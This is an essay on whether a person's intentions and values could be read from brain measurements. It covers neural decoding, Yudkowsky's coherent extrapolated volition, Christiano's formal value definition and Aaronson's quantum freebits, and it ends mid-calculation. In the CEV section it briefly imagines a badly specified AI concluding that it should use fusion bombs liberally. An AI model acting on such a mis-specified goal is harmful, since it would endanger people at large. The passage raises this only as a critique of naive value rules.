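# Could a Person's Intentions and Values Be Read from the Brain? Physical Limits, Decoding, and AI Value Learning

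## What it means to read the contents of a mind

Neuroscientists can tell from some recordings of brain activity which picture a person is looking at or which way the person is about to move. Whether measurements could also recover what someone intends and values is a question for physics, neuroscience and philosophy. Read-out means recovering what a mental state is about, or what a person values, from physical measurements of the brain. Guessing at other people's minds from their faces and words is different, since it needs no instrument.

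A person three weeks into a diet reaches for a slice of cake at a birthday party. An observer with a good enough instrument might want to read the movement of the hand toward the plate, the craving for cake, and any plan behind the movement, such as eating this one slice and skipping dinner. The observer might also want to read the wish to lose weight, which the person formed after some thought and would still affirm if asked. All of these can be present at once, even though the wish conflicts with the craving. Someone who read the movement perfectly could predict the bite without knowing that the person would regret it.

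Mental content is what a thought, intention or desire is about, as opposed to the brain activity that carries it. The craving is about the cake, while the wish is about a body some months from now. An intention is a commitment to do a particular thing, whether in the next second or years ahead, so the grasp and the skipped dinner both involve intentions. The craving isn't an intention, because people can crave things without being committed to getting them. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, shown in a choice or a report. By this definition, the dieter has two conflicting preferences, because the choice at the table puts cake above no cake, and the answer on a questionnaire that morning would have put it below.

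Values are what a person cares about, including how they would rank outcomes they have never considered. Most of the difficulty comes from these unconsidered outcomes. Suppose a drug would make a dieter lose ten kilos but permanently remove all their pleasure in food. The dieter has never thought about such a trade, but if they have values in this full sense, there is already a fact about whether it is a good one by those values.

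The targets also differ in how anyone could check a reading. An observer can check the movement by watching for half a second, and the plan by waiting until dinner time. To check the craving or the considered wish, the observer has to ask the dieter, and the answer can be unreliable because people give flattering accounts of their diets. For the drug, there is nothing to compare the reading with until somebody asks the dieter about it, and asking may be what makes the dieter form a view.

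Some AI researchers want AI systems to learn people's values in this full sense. In value learning, an AI infers what people value instead of being given a written list. Researchers are drawn to this approach because nobody knows how to write a list that includes everything important, and a capable system pursuing an incomplete list could harm whatever the list omits. The evidence usually comes from behaviour, such as choices, ratings and text, and brain measurements would be another source.

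### What the instruments measure

The human brain has roughly 8 × 10¹⁰ neurons in about 1,200 cubic centimetres, according to *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013), a study of the physical limits on recording devices. Neurons signal by spikes, electrical pulses of about two milliseconds. Brown University's *Scalable Neuroscience and the Brain Activity Mapping Project* describes a spike as an abrupt change in the voltage across the cell's membrane. The spike starts near the cell body and travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to the synapses, where the cell meets others. For the mouse cortex, the outer layer of the brain, Marblestone and colleagues give a density of roughly one synapse per cubic micrometre, which is a rough guide for people. They also give about 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which works out at some ten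 thousand synapses per neuron.

Some neurons spike 500 or more times a second, and others less than once in ten seconds. If the average is five spikes a second, as some researchers assume, a snapshot would catch about one neuron in a hundred in the middle of a spike. A record of activity therefore has to be a series of snapshots about a millisecond apart.

Measuring the brain can mean recording its structure or its activity. A measurement of structure records which cells a piece of tissue contains and how they connect; a map of the neurons and the synapses between them is a connectome. A measurement of activity records what the cells do over time. Statistical decoding uses recorded activity to guess what that activity corresponds to. The movement the dieter is about to make shows up in activity. But the wish to lose weight persists while the dieter is asleep or talking about football, and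 whatever holds it then probably lies largely in the connections, where neuroscientists also look for long-term memory. An observer who recorded only one evening of neural activity might find no sign of the wish.

Four instruments supply most of the data. An electrode is a fine conductor that a surgeon places in the tissue, where it picks up the voltage changes that nearby neurons cause when they spike. If several cells are within range, software tells them apart by the shapes of their spikes. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the summed currents of very large numbers of neurons active together. The skull weakens and smears the signal, so EEG measures timing well but location poorly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a strong magnet to weakly align the spins of protons in the brain's water. A radio pulse tips the spins over, and as they precess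 they induce a signal in a coil. The oxygen level of the blood changes that signal slightly, and blood flow follows neural activity, so the scanner tracks the blood supply of active tissue, on a timescale of about a second and at a scale far larger than single cells. Electron microscopy shows the structure of dead tissue in great detail but records no neural activity. Technicians preserve the tissue, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with a beam of electrons. Software then follows the outline of every cell from slice to slice.

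These instruments record brain activity, not thoughts. To interpret the recordings, researchers train a decoder, a statistical model that maps brain activity to a label, word, image or choice. *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Each place the instrument measures becomes one dimension of a high-dimensional space, and the pattern of activity at a given time becomes a point in that space. The researchers label each point with what the person was seeing, such as "face" or "house". A learning algorithm then draws a boundary between the face points and the house points, and the researchers test the boundary on recordings they did not use to train it.

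Rathkopf and colleagues count a successful test of this kind as mind reading, provided that the algorithm uses only neural data and the person is not using a code to communicate. Some researchers have hoped to use such a code to let paralysed patients answer questions. The patient would count backwards from 100 for "yes", which raises activity in a language area, and picture a calm lake for "no". The signal comes from the brain, but the patient is telling the doctor something, as one might by blinking. A dieter who used the same code to report a wish to lose weight would be giving an ordinary self-report, with the usual room for self-deception.

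By this standard, mind reading had existed for about twenty years by 2022. That seems a fair use of the term, but the standard is low and leaves two gaps that matter for values. First, a decoder can be accurate even if nobody understands why it works. In an example that Rathkopf and colleagues take from two neuroscientists, a decoder might distinguish viewers of action films from viewers of romantic comedies only because action films have more visual energy. The brain region that supplied the data would then have nothing to do with genre. Second, the label can be much coarser than the thought. Someone who looks at a picture of a chair may think "that's a chair", or may think that it is a Barcelona chair that Mies van der Rohe designed in 1929, and "chair" is a correct label for both thoughts.

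A decoder also needs somebody to supply the labels. Similarly, *Several inaccurate or erroneous conceptions and misleading propaganda about brain-computer interfaces* points out that devices that turn brain signals into commands identify a user's intentions through stimuli or mental tasks the designers chose beforehand, and can't pick up a random thought. Labels are easy to get for a movement or a picture, but nobody can supply them for the dieter's ranking of outcomes the dieter has never considered. A decoder would have to extrapolate that ranking from the ones people have already made.

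Whole brain emulation, by contrast, means a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a detailed scan. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes one way to build it: freeze the brain, go through it layer by layer, record the neurons and the nature of their connections, and load the result into an accurate simulation of how neurons behave. If it works (and Chalmers notes that it can't if neurons do something no computer can calculate), the emulated dieter reaches for the emulated cake. Yet the engineers could build the whole model without interpreting any of it, or knowing which part has to do with cake.

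An emulation would still be useful to someone who wanted to know the dieter's values. They could put it in a thousand situations, ask it about the drug, and restart it from the same state each time. This would give them far more data than we have about one another, but it would be the same kind of data, and they would still have to decide whether the emulation's actions or its questionnaire answers better represent what the person values.

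### The perfect instrument

Herbert Feigl (1967), in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, an essay first published in 1958, defends the claim that experiences are processes in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* dates modern interest in that claim from Feigl's essay and a 1956 paper by U. T. Place. Feigl asked what the most direct evidence for the claim could be and, setting the engineering aside, imagined an "autocerebroscope". A man attends to his own rising anger, or to a tune, while watching a hugely magnified picture of his nerve currents on a screen, as a patient might watch his own heart beating on a fluoroscope, which shows live X-ray images. As his anger grows, something on the screen should grow too.

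Feigl's viewer feels the anger himself, so he can caption each picture, in effect labelling the data for a decoder. A stranger in front of the same screen has only the pictures. Feigl's examples also suit the method because anger and melodies rise and fall while one attends to them, whereas a standing wish to lose weight has no such pattern to look for. He also conceded that no possible observation could show whether the experience *is* the brain process or only runs in parallel with it. Read-out doesn't require an answer to that question, since a dependable correspondence between screen and mind would be enough.

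Later writers mostly drop the "auto" and imagine using the instrument on other people. *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology* (Rainey, Martin and colleagues, 2020) defines the cerebroscope as a notional device that records the activity of every neuron in a brain, millisecond by millisecond. If the dieter were wearing one, we could ask three separate questions.

The first question is whether anyone can measure the physical state of a brain finely enough. The cerebroscope can do this by assumption, but only for spikes. In reality, nobody can record every neuron in a human brain at that speed. And if the details that matter are finer than spikes, such as the state of each synapse or of the molecules in it, then even the cerebroscope is too coarse.

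The next question is whether that state determines the content. Even a single neuron's activity can be measured without being understood. Researchers once found a neuron in a human patient that fired at pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Yuste and Church (2014) compared the discovery to "a message from aliens", which is plainly a signal but gives no hint of what it means. They think that recognising her takes a large ensemble of neurons using a code that nobody has deciphered. More recording might fill this gap in present knowledge.

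The neuroscientist Steven Rose, whom Rainey and colleagues quote, makes a stronger claim. He argues that to interpret a pattern as the experience of seeing a red bus, the cerebroscope would need to have been attached to that brain and body from birth or conception, because the activity makes sense only in light of the whole life that shaped it. A connectome would partly answer this, because it would add the wiring, which the cerebroscope leaves out and which carries the marks of much of a brain's past. But two people might in principle have the same wiring and different pasts. If their thoughts could then be about different things, no record of the brain alone, however detailed, would be enough to determine what a thought was about.

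Even a perfect reading of a person's thoughts may not reveal a complete set of values. An observer with the cerebroscope, the connectome and a faultless dictionary from brain states to thoughts could learn that the dieter wants the cake, wishes to weigh less and plans to skip dinner. The observer may still learn nothing about the dieter's view of the drug, because the dieter may not have one.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, and people who disagree about read-out are often answering different ones. Those who think values can be read in principle hold that a person's physical state determines everything about their mind, so a fine enough measurement would capture their values too. One objection is that the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an arbitrary unknown quantum state, so a complete read-out would miss anything in the mind that depends on such a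 state. Externalists object that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history, which are outside the brain. Others argue that a complete scan would still fit many different sets of values, because someone must first decide which of the dieter's impulses are goals and which are mistakes, and observation can't settle that. The most skeptical view is that no complete set of values exists to be found, since people work out many of their rankings only when they have to choose.

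## The view that values can be read from the brain

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a way to give a powerful AI the right goals when nobody can write those goals down. In the blog post "Mirrors and Paintings", he proposed that the AI's "causal chain" should "start with the state of human brains". The AI might learn that state from a harmless scan "on the neural level by nanotechnology", or infer it "with superhuman precision from external behavior". But the information should not pass through the "noisy, blurry, destructive filter of human beings trying to guess their own morals". *[SEQ RERUN] Mirrors and Paintings*, a page from a later group rereading of Yudkowsky's essays, dates the post to 23 August 2008.

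People leave things out when they guess at their own values. A dieter listing what matters about food might write "being slim" and forget pleasure, because nobody has ever threatened to take it away. An AI working from the list would recommend the weight-loss drug. Yudkowsky's AI could still consider the list, but only as one piece of evidence about the dieter's brain.

He compared the instruction to a forward reference, which is a name that a program uses before defining it. The programmers point at some humans, and the AI has to find out what they were pointing at. The proposal doesn't strictly depend on a scanner, because the AI's target is the state of the brain, and a scan is one way of finding out about it.

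### The argument in three premises

The case for read-out needs three premises:

1. What a person values depends on physical facts about that person. Two people who were physically identical in every respect would value the same things.
2. Someone, or an AI, could measure those facts or infer them from what the person does.
3. An interpreter who knew the facts, and was good enough, could work out the values.

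If all three are true, reading a person's values is possible in principle, however far off it is in practice.

Philosophers call the dependence in the first premise supervenience, meaning that one set of facts cannot differ unless another set differs too. Anyone who thinks people are wholly physical will find some form of supervenience hard to deny, but they can still disagree about which physical facts are relevant. If externalists are right, a brain scan captures only some of the relevant facts, and the AI would also have to study the person's life.

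In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that the standard concept of preference is not enough to define human values, and proposes that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, a value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given situation onward. If Sotala is right, a researcher with a brain scan would at least know what to look for. But the dieter's brain presumably expects a lot of reward from cake, so finding the value function wouldn't by itself show whether the craving or the wish to lose weight should take priority.

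The premise about measurement requires a record only of whatever makes a difference to values, not of every atom. *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis”*, a LessWrong summary of a 2010 paper, gives Chalmers's reply to critics who think that no computer could reproduce human thought. He argues that engineers could emulate the brain as long as it is mechanical, even if it doesn't follow rules as a program does. Commenters disagreed about how much detail this would need. One thought that a neuron was a fairly simple input-output device, while another pointed out that simulating even a single neuron molecule by molecule was far beyond anyone's ability.

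The premise about the interpreter looks the weakest. If *P* is the physical facts and *V* is the values, supervenience guarantees that there is some function *f* with *V* = *f*(*P*), because the same *P* never comes with two different *V*s, but it doesn't specify what *f* is. Similarly, a chess program's strength depends entirely on its code and hardware, but a programmer usually can't tell how strong it is from the code without having it play some games. Someone with a perfect scan of the dieter could likewise be unable to tell what the dieter values. Yudkowsky's plan leaves the search for *f* to the AI.

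### Coherent extrapolated volition

An AI that read the dieter's present values perfectly would also pick up any mistakes in them, such as a belief that the calories in fruit juice don't count. Yudkowsky had already proposed a remedy in 2004, in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV). The AI would extrapolate, or work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that cohere, meaning those on which different people's extrapolations agree.

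The community summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Mirrors and Paintings* describes CEV as having a computer study human brains and work out morality from them. According to the summary, people aren't smart enough to program morality very accurately by hand. The AI must find out what people are like now, including what they believe, what they want and what makes them change their minds. It must then calculate how they would change under better conditions. A scan supplies the facts about people now, but it can't record the result of the calculation, which describes people who have never existed, so the AI also needs a model of how people change.

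This makes the scan's task easier in one way. The dieter's brain only has to contain the habits of thought that would lead the dieter to a verdict on the weight-loss drug, given the facts and time to think, rather than a finished verdict. Such habits are much more plausible than a stored ranking of every possible trade, although CEV still assumes that they lead to a definite verdict.

Telling an AI to learn from people also leaves open which people it should learn from, and which of their features. A commenter on the rereading page objected that human behaviour is diverse, and suggested that the AI instead look at places where violence is common and tend not to do what people there do. Another commenter replied that everyone who ever committed genocide was breathing at the time, so the rule would also count against breathing. A further example was that evil people have not used fusion bombs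 in warfare, so an AI trying to be unlike them should use fusion bombs liberally. In a more sensible version suggested later, the AI works out what distinguishes violent people from people in general and reports back before acting on it. CEV is subtler than any of these rules, since it draws on everyone and on what they would want after reflection. Its designers would still have to specify what counts as knowing more, or as being closer to the person one wishes to be.

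### Christiano's mathematical person

Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposes a way to use brain measurements without anyone having to interpret them. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find the right goals, rather than giving it the goals themselves. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post on both men's ideas, compares this to teaching the AI a good method for ethical reasoning, so its conclusions could be revised, as people's own values have been.

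Christiano, an AI safety researcher, builds the AI's goal in four steps:

1. Researchers collect measurements of one volunteer, including images of the volunteer's brain.
2. They define a mathematical object, *H*, as the simplest model that explains the measurements.
3. They describe a hypothetical setting in which *H* has unlimited computing power and a very long time to think.
4. They define the AI's goal, *U*, by whatever *H* decides on in the end.

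"Simplest" can be defined exactly. Let *x* be everything the volunteer saw and heard during the recording, and *y* the measurements. Then *H* is the shortest computer program *p* for which *p*(*x*) = *y*, and it can also be run on inputs that the volunteer never received. A related method weights every program that fits by 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the weight.

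Only the first step needs a scan. The second uses the scan's data, but nobody has to know what any of it means or even find *H*. The researchers only write down the definition, much as a mathematician can refer to the 10¹⁰⁰th prime number although no one has ever calculated it. We still know that this prime is odd. Similarly, the AI would reason about what *H* would probably decide, without running *H*.

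Christiano in effect makes the volunteer the interpreter. If the volunteer were the dieter, the simulated dieter would think about the trade for as long as necessary and write down an answer, so nobody would need to search the brain images for an attitude to the drug. The brain data are there to ensure that it is the dieter who does the thinking. A short program might fit a few days of typed remarks by imitating the dieter's style, yet fail on new questions. A program that must also reproduce the brain's activity is less likely to be a mere imitation. It still could be, because a brain image also depends on the scanner and the room, and the shortest explanation of the image might be an odd model of a person. Christiano knew that such definitions were risky, and had published *Hazards for formal specifications* four months earlier, in December 2011.

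To his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and not obviously bring about something terrible, a standard he called "not terrible." He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and he told readers on LessWrong that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values.

In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one reader imagined being kidnapped and locked in a box for life to answer a moral question. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or might give the wrong answer out of spite. The reply was that *H* would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by creating very pleasant surroundings and some company. The reader answered that this sounded like an invitation to put off the work indefinitely, and that small early choices about the surroundings could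 have large effects on later ones. A defender of the proposal added that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter. Being able to eat without limit and never gain weight might also change a simulated person's views on pleasure. The answer therefore depends on the setting someone chooses as well as on the brain.

Another objection in the discussion is more technical and matters more for read-out. Christiano had argued that an AI could have sound beliefs about *U* without being able to compute it. People can already guess that *U* would count torture as bad, so an AI that reasons as well as people could guess it too. A critic then imagined replacing the brain images in the definition of *H* with their cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the images, from which nobody can feasibly recover them. The definition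 would now begin with a brute-force search for the images that match the hash. If the hash is long enough to rule out coincidences, the search finds the same images, so *H* and *U* stay the same. People who knew where the hash came from would still expect *U* to count torture as bad, but an AI that had only the definition could not work this out.

The case for read-out tends to assume that if a physical record determines a person's values, the values can be read from it. The hash example shows that a record can determine them completely and still be useless to an interpreter who has no practical way to work them out. This problem doesn't necessarily defeat Christiano's plan, because a real AI would have more than the definition to go on, and a defender hoped that it might realise it could watch people or ask them. But the AI would then learn about values mainly by watching and asking, because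 the brain images would make its goal exact without giving it much usable information about what the goal was.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, another LessWrong post, criticises the plan from the opposite side, for giving up on interpretation too early. It argues that Christiano only formalised a safe way of handing the hard work to simulated people. The post proposes instead that researchers use neuroscience to find the procedure humans use to make decisions, idealise that procedure by its own criteria, and give the result to an AI as its values. For the dieter, this would mean finding out how the brain settles conflicts between cravings and considered wishes, then correcting the process wherever it fails the dieter's existing standards.

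June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project is a later and more detailed attempt to recover values directly. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* describes mental content as starting from sense data that refer to their own occurrence, which combine logically and causally into more complex content. The project also aims to extract a decision algorithm that covers how people decide what to value as well as what to do. A questioner preferred that Christiano's design takes fewer positions on the nature of morality. This is an advantage because a mistake in Ku's theory of content would give the AI the wrong values even if the scan were perfect. Christiano's design avoids that risk by relying on a very long process of reflection that nobody has observed.

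### How could anyone test a read-out?

Two LessWrong users argued in a comment thread about how anyone could test values read from a brain scan. One, who had worked in software testing, thought that an AI should learn human values over a long training period by asking people questions and perhaps running experiments like those in psychology labs. The other, who defended Yudkowsky's approach, linked to two essays by Yudkowsky, including "Mirrors and Paintings", and added that if you need to answer the AI's questions, you are already doing something wrong.

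The tester asked how anyone could be convinced that a scan had revealed more about a person's wishes than introspection did. Even comparing the two would require asking the person questions. Suppose the AI concludes that the tester really wants to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denies it. The AI could be right or it could have a bug, and he saw no way to tell which. He expected questions to be necessary for at least the first ten thousand scans, and he thought nobody would trust values extrapolated from scans without decades of evidence that scanning worked better than introspection.

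The defender replied that the AI must be "correct on strong theoretical grounds". Tests would check the theory's assumptions where possible, but some questions can't be put to a human being. Agreement with the person couldn't be the measure of success, because the AI would have to give better answers than the person where they disagreed. When the defender asked the tester to assume a perfect working simulation of himself, the tester said he usually took things less seriously when magic was involved.

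The tester eventually worked out a version that he called a pretty good argument. Engineers would write an AI program that was provably a good scientist, without programming any neuroscience into it. They would let it design its own scanner and experiments, and spot-check its findings. The defender said this was much closer to the idea, but admitted to not knowing what kind of system could act as the scientist, and said that nobody knew how to do any of this yet.

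The defender is right that a method can be trustworthy beyond the range where people can check it directly. Geologists date rocks far older than any written record because they have measured how fast certain atoms decay and have good reasons to think the rate doesn't change. But geologists agree on what a rock's age means. Even a perfect prediction of the dieter's behaviour wouldn't settle which parts of it express values, and there is a proof that the same behaviour fits many different goals. The defender's theory would therefore have to include a decision about what counts as a person's values, and no test of the scanner or the brain model could show that the decision was right. A provably good scientist would also need someone else to make that decision.

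The tester's preferred standard also has a problem, because if introspection always overrides a scan, no scan can correct the dieter's flattering account of the diet. Some disagreements can be tested in a way that favours neither side in advance. If the AI predicts that the dieter will give up within a month, people can check a month later. The AI could also predict that the dieter will accept its account after thinking it over, but this is weaker evidence, since a clever enough AI might talk people into false accounts of themselves.

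Christiano's plan would make part of the problem testable. If researchers could ever compute *H*, or something close to it, they could give *H* and the living volunteer the same new questions and compare the answers. They could not check the long reflection this way, because no volunteer would live long enough to finish it.

### Later developments

Another participant in the same thread thought the plan would take too long, because if a safe AI had to wait for a full brain scan that left the brain unharmed, other kinds of AI would almost certainly arrive first. Someone replied that reducing the philosophical and mathematical problem to one of scanning technology would itself be an astonishing breakthrough. Both points still seem right. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and nobody can yet scan a living human brain neuron by neuron.

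Around 2010, a LessWrong user described CEV as basically an exercise in applied neuroscience. The user also predicted that before anyone came close to human-level AI, a research community would have a tentative draft of human-friendly values based on neuroscience. Years later, the same user called this a path not taken and observed that newer proposals tend to rely on a powerful AI to work out the structure of the human mind by itself.

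Christiano continued to use idealised reflection to define what is good. In *Indirect decision theory*, a post from his later blog on AI control, he measures how good a world is by how good he would judge it to be after such reflection. He also wrote there that he was not yet convinced that people couldn't delegate decision theory itself, the study of how an agent should choose, to an AI.

According to a participant's summary of a later discussion on LessWrong, Yudkowsky now thinks that people should stop trying to produce a theory of AI alignment directly and should instead build augmented humans who can produce aligned AI. When another researcher asked how the augmented humans would do this, he said that was for them to work out.

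## The view that quantum physics keeps part of a mind unreadable

The case for read-out assumes that someone could measure the physical facts that determine a person's values. Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum mechanics, questioned this kind of assumption in a 1932 lecture, which *Nature* printed as *Light and Life* (1933). He argued that trying to find out what each atom does in an animal's organs would kill the animal. He concluded that experiments on living things must leave some physical details uncertain, and suggested that this gives an organism just enough freedom "to hide its ultimate secrets from us".

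In a 1938 lecture, collected in *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, Bohr compared measuring atoms with introspection. A physicist can't observe an atom without interacting with it, and Bohr said that people who try to analyse an emotion hardly have it any longer. For example, a dieter who examined a craving might find it fading. But Bohr said he meant only a comparison and wasn't suggesting any closer link between atomic physics and psychology.

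Bohr's 1932 argument applies only to living animals. An observer could still trace the dieter's atoms after the dieter died, and Chalmers's procedure for emulating a brain begins by freezing it. The argument also matters only if values depend on what individual atoms are doing. People survive X-rays and electrodes in the brain, and doctors learn a lot from both without locating individual atoms.

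In a 1951 BBC radio talk, Alan Turing defended the idea that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. He said this assumed that a brain's behaviour was in principle predictable by calculation, and that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had thought quantum mechanics made such prediction impossible even in theory. Eddington was relying on the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be definite. Turing's editor, Jack Copeland, hinted at a connection between this remark and the "oracle", an imaginary device from Turing's early work that answers questions no computer can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* rejects this reading because Turing didn't mention oracles in the talk, and points instead to the quantum mechanics he had read in his youth. In 1953 Turing told a friend he was trying to invent a new quantum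 mechanics, "but it won't really work".

### A limit that technology could not remove

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay for Turing's centenary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asks whether Bohr was right. He wants to know whether quantum mechanics seriously limits how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a particular brain without destroying it. He separates this from the question of whether a computer could pass for a human. A program might talk just like a person without being able to predict what the dieter will say next.

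Aaronson argues that if brains can't be copied even in principle, quantum mechanics may be needed to explain why. He was replying to an online commenter who thought invoking it was excessive, since brains are hard to copy for many ordinary reasons. Aaronson points out that if scanners are too big or too slow, someone can always imagine a swarm of tiny robots that are small and fast enough. An obstacle that no imagined technology could overcome has to come from the laws of physics. As far as he can tell, classical physics doesn't supply one, since it contains no known principle that stops an observer from measuring a system as precisely as they like without disturbing it.

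Quantum mechanics does supply one, in the no-cloning theorem. A classical bit is either 0 or 1, and an observer can read it as harmlessly as looking at a light switch. The quantum counterpart, a qubit, can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition:

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

Here |0⟩ and |1⟩ are two distinguishable states, such as two polarisations of a photon, and α and β are numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A measurement that distinguishes |0⟩ from |1⟩ gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result. The observer learns one bit, and the qubit no longer carries the original α and β. An observer with a million copies of the qubit could estimate α and β by measuring the copies in different ways, so an observer with only one might try to copy it before measuring.

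To see why this fails, suppose a machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly onto a blank qubit that starts as |0⟩:

|0⟩|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩  and  |1⟩|0⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Quantum evolution is linear, which means that the machine acts on a sum by acting on each term separately. Given the unknown qubit, it must therefore produce

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two genuine copies would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

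The two results can match only if αβ = 0, which means the qubit was simply 0 or 1 all along. So no machine can copy every possible state. (Someone who knows how a qubit was prepared can of course prepare another one the same way.)

Killing the animal doesn't get around this, though it might get around Bohr's argument. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state to another place, but it necessarily destroys the original. Researchers have also proposed designs for copy-protected quantum software. In at least a few special cases, they have shown that a physical object could interact with the world in interesting ways while hiding the information anyone would need to predict its future behaviour. Aaronson thinks it is at least possible that people are somewhat like this.

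### Freebits

Aaronson thinks it is a mistake to look for freedom in the randomness of quantum measurements, as many writers have, because that randomness follows exact and knowable odds. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability that it decays in the next hour, and nobody credits the atom with free will. If a robot used radioactive decay to make random choices, replacing the atoms with a computer simulation of them wouldn't take away any freedom the robot had. An observer who knew the exact odds of every choice the dieter might make would have an excellent model of the dieter.

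He therefore needs a deeper kind of unpredictability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Most people would agree that there is a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but they would disagree about the chance that humans will contact aliens within 500 years, and there is no accepted way to calculate it. Someone facing Knightian uncertainty might give only a range, such as a 10 to 30% chance that a homeowner will default.

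A freebit is a qubit for which even the most complete physical description involves Knightian uncertainty. Physicists who know a qubit's state can calculate the odds of each outcome of any measurement on it, but if nobody could ever have learned the state, they can't calculate even those odds. A classical bit couldn't be unpredictable in this way, because a good enough observer could read it.

Most qubits aren't freebits. Suppose physicists detect a beam of photons whose polarisation drifts in a way they can't explain, then find that the beam comes from a laser in the next room. They could have measured the laser without disturbing it and predicted the odds for the photons. Aaronson calls such a source a past macroscopic determinant. A freebit can't have such a determinant anywhere in its history, so its state must go back to the beginning of the universe, where no known law fixes the details.

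Aaronson considers the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, as a possible source of freebits. Its photons constantly reach the Earth and interact readily with matter. But the hot early universe may count as a macroscopic determinant, and someone deep in a mine would be shielded from the radiation and so would presumably lose their freedom until they came back up. He concludes that this radiation can't be the only source, and he doesn't know whether freebits exist at all.

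Freedom that depends on the Big Bang also seems odd, since nobody chose how the universe began. Aaronson answers that microscopic laws work equally well in both directions of time, so a choice today could help determine some microscopic detail of the past if that detail left no record anywhere. A reader can reject this answer and still accept that freebits would make choices unpredictable, which is the claim that bears on read-out.

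### From a photon to a decision

In a 1932 letter, the 19-year-old Turing guessed that the will controls the atoms in some part of the brain and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. Aaronson describes a physical process that could produce a similar amplification. An electron in the brain absorbs a photon, which slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, a pore that lets sodium into a neuron. The channel opens when it would otherwise have stayed shut, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in response. Neuroscientists already model the opening of these channels as random. They don't know how much of the randomness comes from quantum events and how much from ordinary jostling of molecules, and one of them, Sebastian Seung, called this more of a physics question.

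The story supports freebits only if two conditions hold. First, the disturbance must grow large enough soon enough to affect a decision, and nobody knows whether this growth takes seconds, hours or days. Second, the photon must have no large-scale effects except through the brain. If it also left a readable trace elsewhere, an observer could use that trace to learn what the photon was going to do.

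Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the picture. He claims only that it isn't obviously crazier than the alternatives and that evidence could refute it. If physicists could trace every qubit that reaches a brain back to a macroscopic determinant, there would be no freebits. The picture would also fail if the brain amplified microscopic events too slowly or always with readable side effects, or if people turned out, for whatever reason, to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators.

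People are already fairly predictable, as advertisers know. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a user would press next based on their earlier presses, and it was right about 70% of the time. He argues that partial predictability is compatible with freebits. If a machine could predict what people eat for dinner and which socks they wear, but not their life-changing decisions, most people would still feel free.

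Another objection is that the weather is also chaotic, and nobody thinks it has free will. Aaronson imagines a supercomputer that gives a 23% chance of a storm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. One more butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but would hardly change the forecast, which already averages over millions of unmeasured disturbances. He thinks brains may be different, because a neuron fires when its input crosses a threshold. A tiny push to a neuron just below its threshold could change the odds of a decision, and one bad decision can change the rest of someone's life.

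In the objection Aaronson takes most seriously, an AI program that can pass for human uses the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room to break ties between options it rates about equally. If the gerbil's movements depend on freebits, the AI is free in Aaronson's sense until someone unplugs the box. This seems absurd, since the gerbil contributes nothing to the AI's intelligence. According to the objection, putting the source of unpredictability inside the neurons shouldn't make a difference.

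Aaronson answers that the box is a separate part, which anyone could replace without changing the AI's program, whereas the brain's microscopic noise may not be separable from its thinking. Tiny robots could record every synapse and build a copy, but the copy might lack something at a smaller scale that matters to thought. Smaller robots could then look for it, but at some point they would be measuring quantum features and changing them. He admits that this could be wrong, because there may be a gap of many orders of magnitude between the smallest details that matter to thinking and the scale at which the no-cloning theorem would prevent copying.

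### Measuring a vesicle

Calculating how much a measurement must disturb a small but clearly important part of the brain gives a sense of that gap. Neurons pass signals across most synapses by releasing chemicals from synaptic vesicles, which are bubbles about 40 nanometres across. A vesicle of that size, slightly denser than water, has a mass of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ kg.

The uncertainty principle relates the uncertainty in position, Δx, to the uncertainty in momentum, Δp:

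Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2, where ħ ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds

Suppose an observer locates the vesicle to within 1 nanometre, a fortieth of its width. Since momentum is mass times speed, the smallest possible uncertainty in its speed along that direction is

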